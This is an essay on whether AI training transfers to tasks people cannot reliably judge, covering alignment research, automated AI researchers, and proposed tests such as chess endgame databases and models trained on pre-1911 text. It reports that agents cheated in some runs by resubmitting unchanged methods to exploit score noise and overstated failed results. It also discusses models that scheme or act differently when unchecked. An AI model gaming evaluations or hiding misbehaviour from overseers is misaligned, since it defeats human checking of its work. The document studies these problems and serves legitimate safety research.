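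A fuzzy task can still be easy to judge. Nobody can write exact rules for deciding whether a photograph shows a bus, but almost anyone can tell, so developers can train a model on people's answers. Bowkis and colleagues worry about a narrower class, *hard-to-supervise* fuzzy tasks, on which human judgement is systematically wrong. Adding more judges doesn't correct a mistake they all share, as is also true of a vote among models.

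Most nineteenth-century physicists believed that light travelled through a medium called the aether, and asking more of them would probably have produced the same answer. Physicists abandoned the idea only after Michelson and Morley's experiments in 1887 and Einstein's special theory of relativity in 1905.

| Task | Is there a clear test of success? | Can people judge the result reliably? |
|---|---|---|
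| Prove a theorem | Yes | Yes |
| Say whether a photograph shows a bus | No | Yes |
| Write a readable summary | No | Mostly |
| Decide what an experiment on a weak AI system implies about a stronger one | No | Often not |
| Choose which research direction to pursue | No | Often not |

### Why people judge research and strategy badly

Many of the problems people most want superhuman help with belong in the last two rows. A funder who backs one research direction may learn a decade later what it produced, but never learns what the rejected directions would have produced.

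Working out what an experiment implies can be just as hard. Researchers can't put a powerful AI system in a position to do serious harm and wait to see whether it does, so they study substitutes, such as its answers on honesty tests or the behaviour of a weaker model that they deliberately made misaligned. Someone then has to judge how much the results reveal about the powerful system, and further measurement can't settle that.

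The difficulty grows when people combine many results that share assumptions. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each provide evidence that a new model isn't *scheming*, meaning covertly pursuing a goal of its own. Suppose a reader starts at even odds and each paper halves the odds of scheming. If the papers are independent, the chance of scheming falls to about 0.1%. But if all ten rest on one assumption that has a 10% chance of being false, and provide no evidence if it is, the chance is about 5%, roughly 50 times higher. A reader who treated the papers as independent would then be badly overconfident, even if each paper were sound on its own terms.

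Planning against an opponent is also hard to test because people rarely get to repeat the experiment. A chess program can play millions of games with a clear result under the rules, while a government in a trade negotiation tries one plan once. If one plan would work 60% of the time and another 50%, people would need nearly 400 trials of each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 0.05 significance threshold. A single success is therefore very weak evidence that the plan was good, and even the long comparison would be unreliable if the opponent adapted between trials.

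Leike (2024), in *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes two ways to get labels when ordinary annotators can't supply them. Researchers can run something, such as a computer program, and see what happens, or they can hire someone more expert. But eventually there is no one more expert to hire, and nobody wants to learn some outcomes by experiment, such as Leike's example of whether an AI agent's long series of actions harmed a human.

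Leike counts alignment research among the hard fuzzy tasks. In *Alignment is not solved*, he writes that Anthropic made little progress on such tasks in 2025, though its scalable oversight research focused on them for much of the year. He doesn't know why, but his best guess is that the fuzzy tasks for which his team has labels don't benefit from step-by-step reasoning, so techniques that rely on reasoning had little to improve.

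### Training on a substitute that nobody can validate

If people can't label a task, developers can train on a related one that people can label. This is the same bet as easy-to-hard training, except that the two tasks may differ in kind as well as in difficulty. Bowkis and colleagues argue that on hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks, nobody can tell whether the bet has paid off:

1. Developers want a model that does the *true task* well, such as designing an experiment that reveals whether another model is behaving honestly.
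2. People can't score such designs reliably, so developers train on a *training proxy*, such as predicting the results of existing honesty tests.
3. For this to work, a model that does well on the proxy has to do well on the true task. That link has to survive the move from training to real use, and so does the model's performance.
4. To check the link, developers would have to compare scores on the proxy with scores on the true task.
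5. They have no trustworthy scores on the true task, which is why they needed a proxy.

This proxy might work, because both tasks involve predicting how models behave, and a model that learned to predict test results might come to understand what makes other models honest or dishonest. But if the existing tests all miss a certain kind of lie, a model could predict every result correctly and still design experiments that miss it. Bowkis and colleagues conclude that the proxy is no better than the tests it is based on.

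They are less worried about the move from training to real use, because developers can continue training on data from deployment. That would help a model maintain its performance on the proxy. It's less clear how this training would reveal that the proxy no longer tracked the true task, since the new data would lack the same scores as the old data.

The argument is about what people can know, and it leaves open whether transfer happens. A model trained on honesty tests might design excellent experiments. Bowkis and colleagues see two ways to find out whether it would. Researchers could develop a theory of generalization that can predict when transfer will occur, or get better at judging the true task, perhaps by having AI systems help break it into parts that people can judge.

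One objection is that physics has made enormous progress even though human science has never had an agreed test of good judgement. Bowkis and colleagues reply that physics progressed by trying ideas, watching some fail and revising them, which works less well in fields such as psychology, where hypotheses are harder to test. Alignment is close to a worst case, because the failure that corrected a mistake might be the release of a dangerous system. A laboratory that let a model choose its next battery material could make several bad choices without serious harm and learn from them, so the argument is much weaker for research in which failures do little damage and are easy to see.

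Human researchers also make errors that their colleagues miss, but Bowkis and colleagues expect AI researchers' errors to be harder to find, partly because they may not resemble human errors. For example, an AI agent might save a test for scheming in a file called "scheming_test.py", which would reveal the test's purpose to the model being tested. A human reviewer might not think to check the file name, because a human researcher would be unlikely to choose it.

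### Will broader training be enough?

Dario Amodei expects training on checkable tasks to carry over to tasks that nobody can check. In a February 2026 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, he compares reinforcement learning with the early history of pretraining. As he recalls it, OpenAI trained GPT-1 on a narrow collection of fiction, and getting better at that kind of text did little to improve the model on other kinds. GPT-2 trained on a broad sample of web pages and began to generalize. Given a list of houses with their sizes and prices, it could roughly continue the pattern, although it had never seen that exact task.

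Amodei thinks reinforcement learning is going through the same change. Developers started with mathematics competitions, moved on to programming and are now adding many other tasks. He says they aim to train on enough different tasks that models generalize to skills outside the training set, rather than to cover every skill.

Patel objected that if Amodei believed this, he wouldn't keep distinguishing tasks that can be verified from tasks that can't. Amodei answered that he already sees "substantial generalization" from the first kind to the second, so he is almost certain that developers have a reliable path to both. He gave a 90% chance that AI would amount to a "country of geniuses in a data center" within ten years. Part of his remaining doubt concerned planning a mission to Mars, making a fundamental discovery like the gene-editing method CRISPR, and writing a novel.

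These examples are hard to check for different reasons. It is easy to tell whether a Mars mission has arrived, but only after years of work and at enormous cost. Other laboratories can test a new gene-editing method once someone has proposed it. A novel has no clear test of success, though readers can say whether they like it. None of the three is clearly a task that people would systematically misjudge even after seeing the result, so models could master them all and still leave the class of tasks that worries Bowkis and colleagues largely untested.

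Bowkis and colleagues reply to Amodei that models do write well, and writing is a fuzzy task, but people can give reliable feedback on it. They think models learned to write from that feedback, or from criticising their own drafts, on tasks much like the ones they now perform. If so, good writing is not evidence that training on mathematics and code transfers to fuzzy tasks. Neither side offers an experiment that distinguishes the two explanations. Researchers would have to train a model only on checkable tasks and then test its writing, but commercial models have been trained on both checkable and fuzzy tasks.

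Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argues that success with a proof checker doesn't show that an AI system can judge ideas without one. He describes open-ended learning as generating ideas, selecting the good ones and building on them. A proof checker can do the selecting in formal mathematics, but economics, philosophy and strategy have no equivalent, so people rely on their own sense of whether an idea holds together. Byrnes expects some future AI system to acquire this sense in every field, as humans did.

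The machine-checked proofs of 2026 are therefore weak evidence for Amodei's claim. Studies of AI systems that do research are more relevant if the research had no external judge.

### Automated researchers with a score to raise

Jiaxin Wen led an Anthropic project in which several AI agents did alignment research, searching in parallel for better methods of weak-to-strong training. Wen's team reported that the agents outperformed a limited human baseline. But a program scored each attempt by the strong model's performance, so the agents' task had a clear measure of success.

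Leike, one of Wen's collaborators, acknowledged this limit in a post on X, writing that most alignment research is "not very crisp" and takes research taste to evaluate. The team chose the problem because a solution would help people supervise automated researchers on fuzzier problems.

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) covers a wider range of problems, with ten faults in language models that include deception, making up information and agreeing with whatever the user believes. For each fault, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 read earlier research, proposed training methods and tried them on a small open model. Each trial allowed about 30 minutes of training on one processor, and the agents worked for up to 48 hours.

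Three to five public benchmarks measured each fault. A method's score on a benchmark was the share of the distance it closed between the untrained model and a perfect result:

closed = (score − baseline) / (optimum − baseline)

The researchers combined the benchmarks with a geometric mean, which multiplies *n* values and takes the *n*th root. A method that closed 80%, 80% and 10% of the distance on three benchmarks would have an ordinary average of 57% but a geometric mean of 40%. A method that left any benchmark unimproved would score zero, so an agent couldn't score well by exploiting one benchmark and ignoring the rest. The evaluation also rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

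The methods carried over well to new settings. For all ten faults, the leading method beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. Methods the researchers selected with the help of that benchmark kept their gains on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger. These methods also reduced the faults in almost all of the open-ended conversations in which another AI system tried to provoke bad behaviour.

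Chen and colleagues also asked 28 experienced safety researchers for ideas on seven of the faults, giving them up to eight hours each. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison favored the agents. The people could not test and revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 scored attempts, so luck inflated it. Starting the agents from a human idea did not improve their results.

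This is good evidence that agents can find training methods that work beyond the tests they are optimizing, but weak evidence that their research judgement transfers to fuzzy tasks. People had already made most of the fuzzy decisions, having chosen the faults, validated the benchmarks and decided how to combine them. Chen and colleagues recommend a similar division of labour, in which people choose or build the benchmarks, agents search for methods and people refine the results.

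Their experiments also show why those decisions matter. When the agents optimized only one benchmark, the resulting methods did not generalize. Chen and colleagues discovered this because they had other benchmarks for comparison, a check that Bowkis and colleagues say is missing for hard-to-supervise tasks. The agents also cheated in 2.4% of 1,601 recorded runs, for example by resubmitting an unchanged method in the hope that random variation would raise its score. Cheating would be harder to define on a task without fixed rules.

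Leike hopes to turn more of alignment research into tasks like these. Where no measure exists, he suggests that people write a detailed list of criteria, let agents optimize against it, and revise it until it is hard to exploit. This could make a fuzzy task precise enough to train on, but someone still has to notice when a high-scoring result is bad.

### When events supply the answer

Anyone can score a forecast once the outcome is known, even though forecasting looks like a fuzzy task because the forecaster has to weigh scattered and conflicting evidence about, say, an election or a war. A common measure is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, so a forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't.

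Forecasters get the best average score by reporting the probabilities they actually believe. If an event has a 70% chance of happening, a forecaster who says 70% will average 0.21 over many such events, while one who says 95% will average about 0.27, which is worse. Developers could train a model on this score without asking anybody to judge its reasoning, so forecasting tournaments are also crisp tasks, even if they don't look like it. They are less artificial than most because, for recent questions, nobody knew the answers when the forecasters made their predictions. A model that beat the best human forecasters would show that it could weigh uncertain evidence better than they do, which is much of what a strategist needs.

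Strategy also requires comparing options, but people see the outcome of only the option they choose. A model might assign one negotiation plan a 70% chance of success and another 40%. If the government follows the first plan, nobody learns whether the 40% estimate for the second was accurate. Tournament questions also need a date and precise wording, which "Was this research programme worth pursuing?" lacks.

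Bowkis and colleagues mention forecasting as a possible training proxy. A model that learned to predict the results of alignment experiments might also become good at predicting whether another model will scheme after that model is released. Known experimental results could provide the training labels, but a model that schemed successfully would try to prevent anyone from finding out that it had.

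### Two studies without a score

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, came closer to testing research judgement. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers and asked AI agents to answer them from scratch. One question was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about how to detect when the data given to a certain type of model have changed in character. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8, the same model that Chen and colleagues used, and had six days and $3,000 of model use for each question, plus processors for their experiments. Researchers who had written the original papers then reviewed the results as they would a conference submission.

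The reviewers rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had done all of the engineering, including repairing faulty computing environments and running hundreds of experiments, although 9 of 11 collaborators surveyed beforehand had expected them to get stuck in errors they couldn't fix. Their first hypotheses resembled those of the original authors, but the agents tested them on small or artificial datasets, dropped them when the results were disappointing and presented the failures as findings. Viet Nguyen, one of the reviewers, said it was "a huge leap" to infer from a few failed signals that no useful signal existed.

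Leike has suggested that taste is only a small bottleneck, since decisions that depend on it take up very little of his team's time. But the agents' records show that such decisions can matter a lot even when they are quick. In the personas study, the agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. Both agents gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and never fundamentally changed course, though they finished with more than half of their budget for model use unspent, and better engineering afterwards could not fix the papers.

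Together with Chen and colleagues' results, this is evidence against the strong form of Amodei's claim, at least for models of mid-2026. Agents running on Opus 4.8 beat the ideas of experienced researchers when they had a score to raise, but without one they did competent engineering and made poor decisions about what to do with it. The comparison is imperfect because the studies used different software and different questions, and the agents with a score could learn from about 150 scored attempts. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of their experiments with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, and found nearly all the same faults.

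Two papers are a very small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI system had written them. They may also have preferred their own approach to the question. Ordinary peer review is also an unreliable standard. When the organisers of NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, sent the same submissions to two separate committees, the decisions differed for about a quarter of them. A second committee would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. Still, both of the agents' papers were so weak that Kirgis and colleagues doubt that bias explains the result.

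This task had no clear-cut test of success, unlike the others, which only seemed to lack one. But it wasn't clearly hard to supervise, because the reviewers had spent months on the same questions and could explain what was wrong. The agents failed at fuzzy work that specialists can judge, so the study doesn't show how a model would do where specialists are systematically mistaken.

The agents also had AI reviewers, which raised many of the same objections as the human reviewers. The AI reviewer built into the agents' software never recommended acceptance. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims rather than rethinking the research. These results might mean that models can already judge research better than they can do it, in which case developers could use their judgements as a training signal. But both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything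 would have done just as well.

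## What evidence would settle the question?

Most results on easy-to-hard generalization are compatible with more than one explanation. Suppose one person thinks transfer continues past the limit of human ability and another thinks it fails there. Both expect training on easy problems to help a model on a college exam, since people can solve college problems. The first might give success a probability of 0.90 and the second 0.85, so success would barely favor the first view.

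Someone who starts at even odds between the two views can calculate how far a success should move them:

P(continues | success) = 0.90 / (0.90 + 0.85) ≈ 51%

The exam has moved them by one percentage point. A failure would move them further, to 40%, but both sides think failure is unlikely. If the two views had given success probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, a success would have moved them to 80%. Reaching 80% through tests like the college exam would take about 24 independent successes, and results from similar models on similar exams are not independent.

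More of the usual experiments will therefore do little to settle the question. A useful test is one for which the two views imply different results, and its correct answers must come from a source other than the people who supervise the training.

### Chess endings with known perfect play

Programs often compute the databases of perfect play in chess endings by *retrograde analysis*, which works backwards from the end of the game, as *Learning to Play* (2026) explains. The program starts with checkmates, then finds every position from which a player can reach one, then every position from which the opponent can't avoid those, and so on. The correct moves are sometimes counterintuitive. *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection* (2016) describes databases that cover every position with up to six pieces, and seven-piece databases that take up more than a hundred terabytes.

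Researchers could train a model on chess endings that strong players handle reliably and test it on endings that no person plays correctly. Six-piece positions come up fairly often in real games, so the 2016 paper could check game records against a database to measure human error. The same records could show where strong players start to fail. The database would also supply labels for training on the hard endings, so researchers could measure all three terms of SGR on problems that no person can solve.

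Results from two very simple endings that people can win show how to run such a test. *Zero-Shot Weight-Space Programming Across a Difficulty-Graded Ladder of Two-Player Games* (2026) scored networks on every legal position. With a king and rook against a lone king, a network built from hand-derived rules won from 62% of positions against one optimal defender, but could force checkmate against every possible defence from only 9%. Testing against one strong opponent can therefore greatly overstate a model's ability. A second network with the same kind of architecture read its moves from the database and forced checkmate from all 175,168 positions, so the first network didn't fail because its design was too simple for perfect play. Researchers would need the same control before attributing a model's failure on hard endings to poor transfer.

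A language model may have seen database analysis in its pretraining text, so a model that learned chess from scratch would give a cleaner result. The gains in Burns and colleagues' chess experiment had disappeared by a puzzle rating of 2000, well within human ability, so transfer might fade long before the test reached positions beyond human ability. Even a clear success might not extend to other kinds of problems, because chess has fixed rules and its hard endings use the same pieces as easy ones.

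### Open problems with a limit on training difficulty

Models have already proved theorems that no mathematician had proved, but OpenAI did not say how difficult the problems used to train the model behind its 722 manuscripts were. A developer could set a limit on difficulty in advance, for example by training only on problems that undergraduates have solved, and publish the list of problems. The model would then attempt open conjectures in Lean, and Lean's kernel would check its proofs. The limit would have to apply at every stage where the model gets a reward, including any practice with Lean. Outsiders would need access to the training records to confirm that the developer kept to the limit.

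The developer would also need a version of the model without the easy training, because pretraining might account for any proofs. Successes would probably be rare. GPT-6 Astra resolved only five of Epoch's 68 conjectures, even with extra attempts. Suppose the version with the easy training solved five and the version without it solved none. If the two were equally good and only one of them solved each problem, there would be a one in 16 chance that the same version solved all five, which misses the usual 0.05 threshold for statistical significance. A few hundred less famous open problems would make a better test.

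### Removing the hard material from pretraining

A limit on training problems leaves pretraining leakage untouched, because the model may still have read research papers that contain most of a solution. Researchers could measure the effect of leakage by pretraining three models:

- one on a full collection of text;
- one on the same collection without college-level science;
- one on the same collection without an equal amount of randomly chosen text.

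All three models would then get the same easy training and take the same college exam. Suppose the training raised the first model's score by nine points, the second's by two and the third's by eight. Most of the gain would have depended on the college-level text, since removing the same amount of other text made little difference.

Lee and colleagues' arithmetic models had no pretraining and still progressed from short sums to long ones, so some transfer occurs without leakage. The experiment would be much harder to run for natural science. College physics appears in encyclopedias, news stories and online discussions, and the researchers would have to find all of it. The experiment could show how far leakage explains the existing results, but it could not measure transfer beyond human ability, because the exam would consist of problems that people have solved.

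### Models trained on text up to a fixed date

Researchers can instead train a model only on text written before a certain date and test it on later discoveries. Nobody had made those discoveries when the text was written, but people know the answers now. Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, has suggested training a model on knowledge up to 1911 and seeing whether it can discover general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* (张, 2026) reports that several teams began building such models this year.

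A much cheaper test would be to disguise an old discovery and give it to an existing model. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) tried this, asking a 20-billion-parameter model which of two rival accounts, such as special relativity and Lorentz's aether theory, was a reinterpretation of the evidence. The model was right 87% of the time with the real names and 48% without them, where guessing would give 50%. The disguise failed for relativity, which the model still picked every time because its algebra is recognisable whatever the symbols are called.

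In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe a 13-billion-parameter model they trained on English text from before 1931. They showed it a few Python programs and asked it to write new ones, although its training text predates digital computers. It solved some of the problems, but every correct answer was a single simple line or a small change to one of the examples. In the best case, it replaced a plus sign with a minus sign to turn a function that encodes a message into one that decodes it. Levine and colleagues report that performance on this test improves slowly but steadily as such models grow.

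Attempts at physics have gone worse. Michael Hla, an independent researcher, trained a model on text written before 1900. Its model card, *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)*, lists 3.29 billion parameters. Hla described phenomena to it such as the photoelectric effect, which helped lead physicists to quantum theory. According to 张, the model once suggested that light breaks up into many independent pulses, which is close to the idea of light quanta, but it usually failed and mostly imitated the language of old physics texts. Hla also gave it the lift thought experiment that helped Einstein towards general relativity. Anyone who chooses hints for such a test already knows the answer, so the hints can reveal part of it.

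These failures are weak evidence against transfer, because even someone who expects transfer to continue would not expect models this small to discover relativity. The old text is also poor training data. In Levine and colleagues' experiments, training on standard machine transcriptions of old books was only 30% as efficient as training on human transcriptions, and simple cleaning raised this to 70%. Their comparison model, which had the same design but was trained on modern web text, did better on standard tests, and removing questions that would have made no sense in 1930 closed only about half the gap.

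A success would be much stronger evidence if no later knowledge had leaked into the model. Some has leaked into the 1930 model, including facts about the United Nations and the division of Germany after the Second World War. A modern model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, also judged its answers during conversational training, and an earlier version of the 1930 model wrote in the style of internet lists after this stage.

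Leakage is hard to rule out from a model's behaviour. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) uses questions about 2,344 historical events and treats correct answers about events after the cutoff as a sign of leakage. This works only if the model can recall events from before the cutoff, since a model that recalled nothing would also pass. *Lüshi-1840* (2026) measures the improbability that a classical Chinese model assigns to accounts of each year's events. The improbability rose gradually, starting before the 1840 cutoff, and it also rose in other models of old text whose training data did not stop there. Researchers therefore have to rely mainly on dating the training documents carefully.

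A series of models with different training cutoffs would provide more information than a single model. *SciTBERT* (2026) provides a model for each year from 2013 to 2025, each trained from scratch on scientific papers, patents and web text available by that year. Researchers could use them to see how performance changes as discoveries get further from the cutoff. These models fill in missing words and don't write out arguments, so they could help rank hypotheses but not develop a theory.

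Fixed-date models could also refute a sceptical claim in *LLMs can't jump* (Zahavy, 2026). Zahavy accepts that a modern language model could plausibly work out the consequences of Einstein's assumptions, but argues that it could not have come up with the assumptions, because there was too little data to infer them from and there were no earlier premises that implied them. Researchers could test the two abilities separately by giving one copy of a pre-1911 model the assumptions and another copy only the evidence. To test easy-to-hard generalization as well, they would first train the model on problems that people of the time could answer reliably, then compare it with a copy that had no such training.

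Historical tests can include only discoveries that people eventually made. A model that rediscovered general relativity from what was known in 1911 would go beyond what anyone knew then, but not beyond what a person could work out.

### Answers that experts know and supervisors don't

Bowkis and colleagues suggest two stand-ins for research tasks that people judge badly. In one, non-experts supervise a model on problems that experts can judge. For example, researchers could train the model on laypeople's labels for medical questions that laypeople reliably get right, then test it on questions where they tend to share a misconception. Doctors would supply the correct answers for scoring only. The model should agree with the doctors if it has learned to report the truth, and with the laypeople if it has learned what convinces its supervisors.

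This addresses a fault that Canavan and colleagues see in the usual test sets. These often contain no feature more salient to a model than truth, so methods can look more reliable than they would be on real tasks. In the medical test, the shared misconception is the competing feature.

The other stand-in is research that people completed after a model's training cutoff. Researchers could train a model on several easier tasks and see which best improves its performance on that research. Bowkis and colleagues point out that older, weaker models would allow more of these tests, because people have finished more research since their cutoffs.

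Early results differ by task. *InquiTree* (2026) tested AI agents on scientific problems drawn from 30 papers and found that the agents did worse on papers published after their training cutoffs. Some of those cutoffs were estimates, and the newer papers may also have been harder. *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (2026) trained models to judge pairs of papers. Training improved six models by 13 to 43 percentage points on 904 pairs from 2025, even though all the papers appeared after the models' release. Two newer models were almost as accurate on papers published after their release as on earlier ones (80.4% against 80.9%, and 81.4% against 83.4%).

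The second result shows that training in judgement can carry over to new papers, but new papers are not necessarily harder to judge. The score is also only as reliable as the standard used to decide which paper in each pair was better.

In both stand-ins, somebody knows the answer. The medical test imitates the gap between laypeople and doctors, and a model's training data includes a great deal of text by doctors. No comparable text exists from a system that understands medicine better than any doctor.

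### Looking for contradictions

Consistency checks also work on problems whose answers humans can't verify. Fluri and colleagues found that a chess program gave opposite evaluations of equivalent positions, and that GPT-4 predicted sports records would improve and then worsen, which is impossible. They also found that an AI judge granted bail to a defendant only after the researchers added a serious crime to the defendant's record.

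A consistency check can sometimes show the minimum size of an error. If a model gives a 60% chance that a law will pass and a 60% chance that it won't, the two add up to 120%. At least one of them must be ten or more percentage points too high, whatever the true chances are.

Researchers could test transfer by counting a model's contradictions as problems get harder and checking whether the rate jumps beyond the limit of human ability. They could first measure how well the number of contradictions predicts the number of mistakes in chess endings, where databases reveal both. A low contradiction rate on uncheckable problems would be only weak evidence of accuracy, and weaker still if developers had trained the model to avoid contradictions. Wen and colleagues' ICM method chooses labels partly for their consistency, so a consistency check would reveal little about whether those labels are right.

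### Predictions made in advance

Both sides can explain almost any result afterwards. To prevent this, each side could publish the accuracy it expects at every level of difficulty before either side sees the answers to the harder problems. An independent group would hold those answers, score the model and compare the results with both predictions.

The predictions have to differ by enough for the test to tell them apart, given how many problems it has. With 200 problems and an accuracy near 30%, the standard error is about three percentage points, so the test could easily distinguish a prediction of 30% from one of 15%, but not from one of 27%.

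*Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026) is an example of registration in a neighbouring field. The project published its locked registration files, raw prompts, model responses and records of human audits. A registered transfer curve would need the same material, plus details of the easy training data. Registration doesn't create new answers, so it works best combined with one of the other tests.

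The table shows which results would count against each side, assuming that the controls worked.

| Test | Against continued transfer | Against a break at the human limit |
|---|---|---|
| Chess endings | Easy training stops helping where strong players start to fail, although training on hard endings still helps | SGR is about the same on both sides of that point |
| Open problems with limited training | Easy training adds no proofs, although training on harder problems does | The easy-trained model proves clearly more conjectures than the untrained one |
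| Hard text removed | The gain largely disappears, but survives the removal of random text | The gain stays about the same, which removes leakage as an explanation |
| Fixed-date models | Much larger models master the science of their time but never get beyond it | A model with no leakage makes a later discovery, and easy training made this more likely |
| Non-expert supervisors | The model repeats its supervisors' mistakes on hard questions | It gives the experts' answers where its supervisors are wrong |
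| Consistency checks | Contradictions become much more common beyond the human limit | Nothing decisive, because consistent answers can be wrong |
| Registered predictions | Accuracy follows the curve that sceptics registered | Accuracy follows the curve that their opponents registered |

### When nobody can check the answers

None of these tests can show that a model's answers are right on problems humans can't check. The remaining option is the theory of generalization that Bowkis and colleagues propose, which researchers might build by studying models' internal processing or by analyzing mathematically how models learn.

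Suppose researchers found that training on easy questions transfers to hard ones when a model uses the same internal representation of truth for both, and fails to transfer when it uses different ones. They could inspect a model and predict which of 100 difficult tasks the training would transfer to before seeing the scores. If their predictions were almost always right, including about the failures, they could inspect the same model while it worked on a problem nobody can check. Finding the shared representation there would be indirect evidence that the model's answer was honest.

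One experiment suggests why it helps to examine what a model has learned as well as its scores. Sendhil Mullainathan, a computer scientist at MIT, and his colleagues trained a model on simulated planetary systems that all obeyed Newton's laws. The model reportedly learned a different law of gravity for each system, and all of them were wrong. Someone who knew this would have good reason to doubt its predictions for a new system, even if it had done well on the old ones.

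A theory of generalization could have the same fault. It might be true everywhere, or only for problems that people can check. Both possibilities predict success in every test that people can score, so the two probabilities in the college exam calculation would be equal, and even odds would stay even. More successful tests could rule out many bad theories but could not show which of these two possibilities is true.

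People would have to decide on other grounds, such as whether the mechanism behind the results depends on humans checking answers. For arithmetic or chess, there is no obvious reason why it would. Honesty is different, because a capable model might recognise when nobody can check its answer and change its behaviour. Researchers could test for this by presenting a problem as uncheckable while secretly holding the answer. But a model capable enough to exploit a lack of checking might also recognise the trick.
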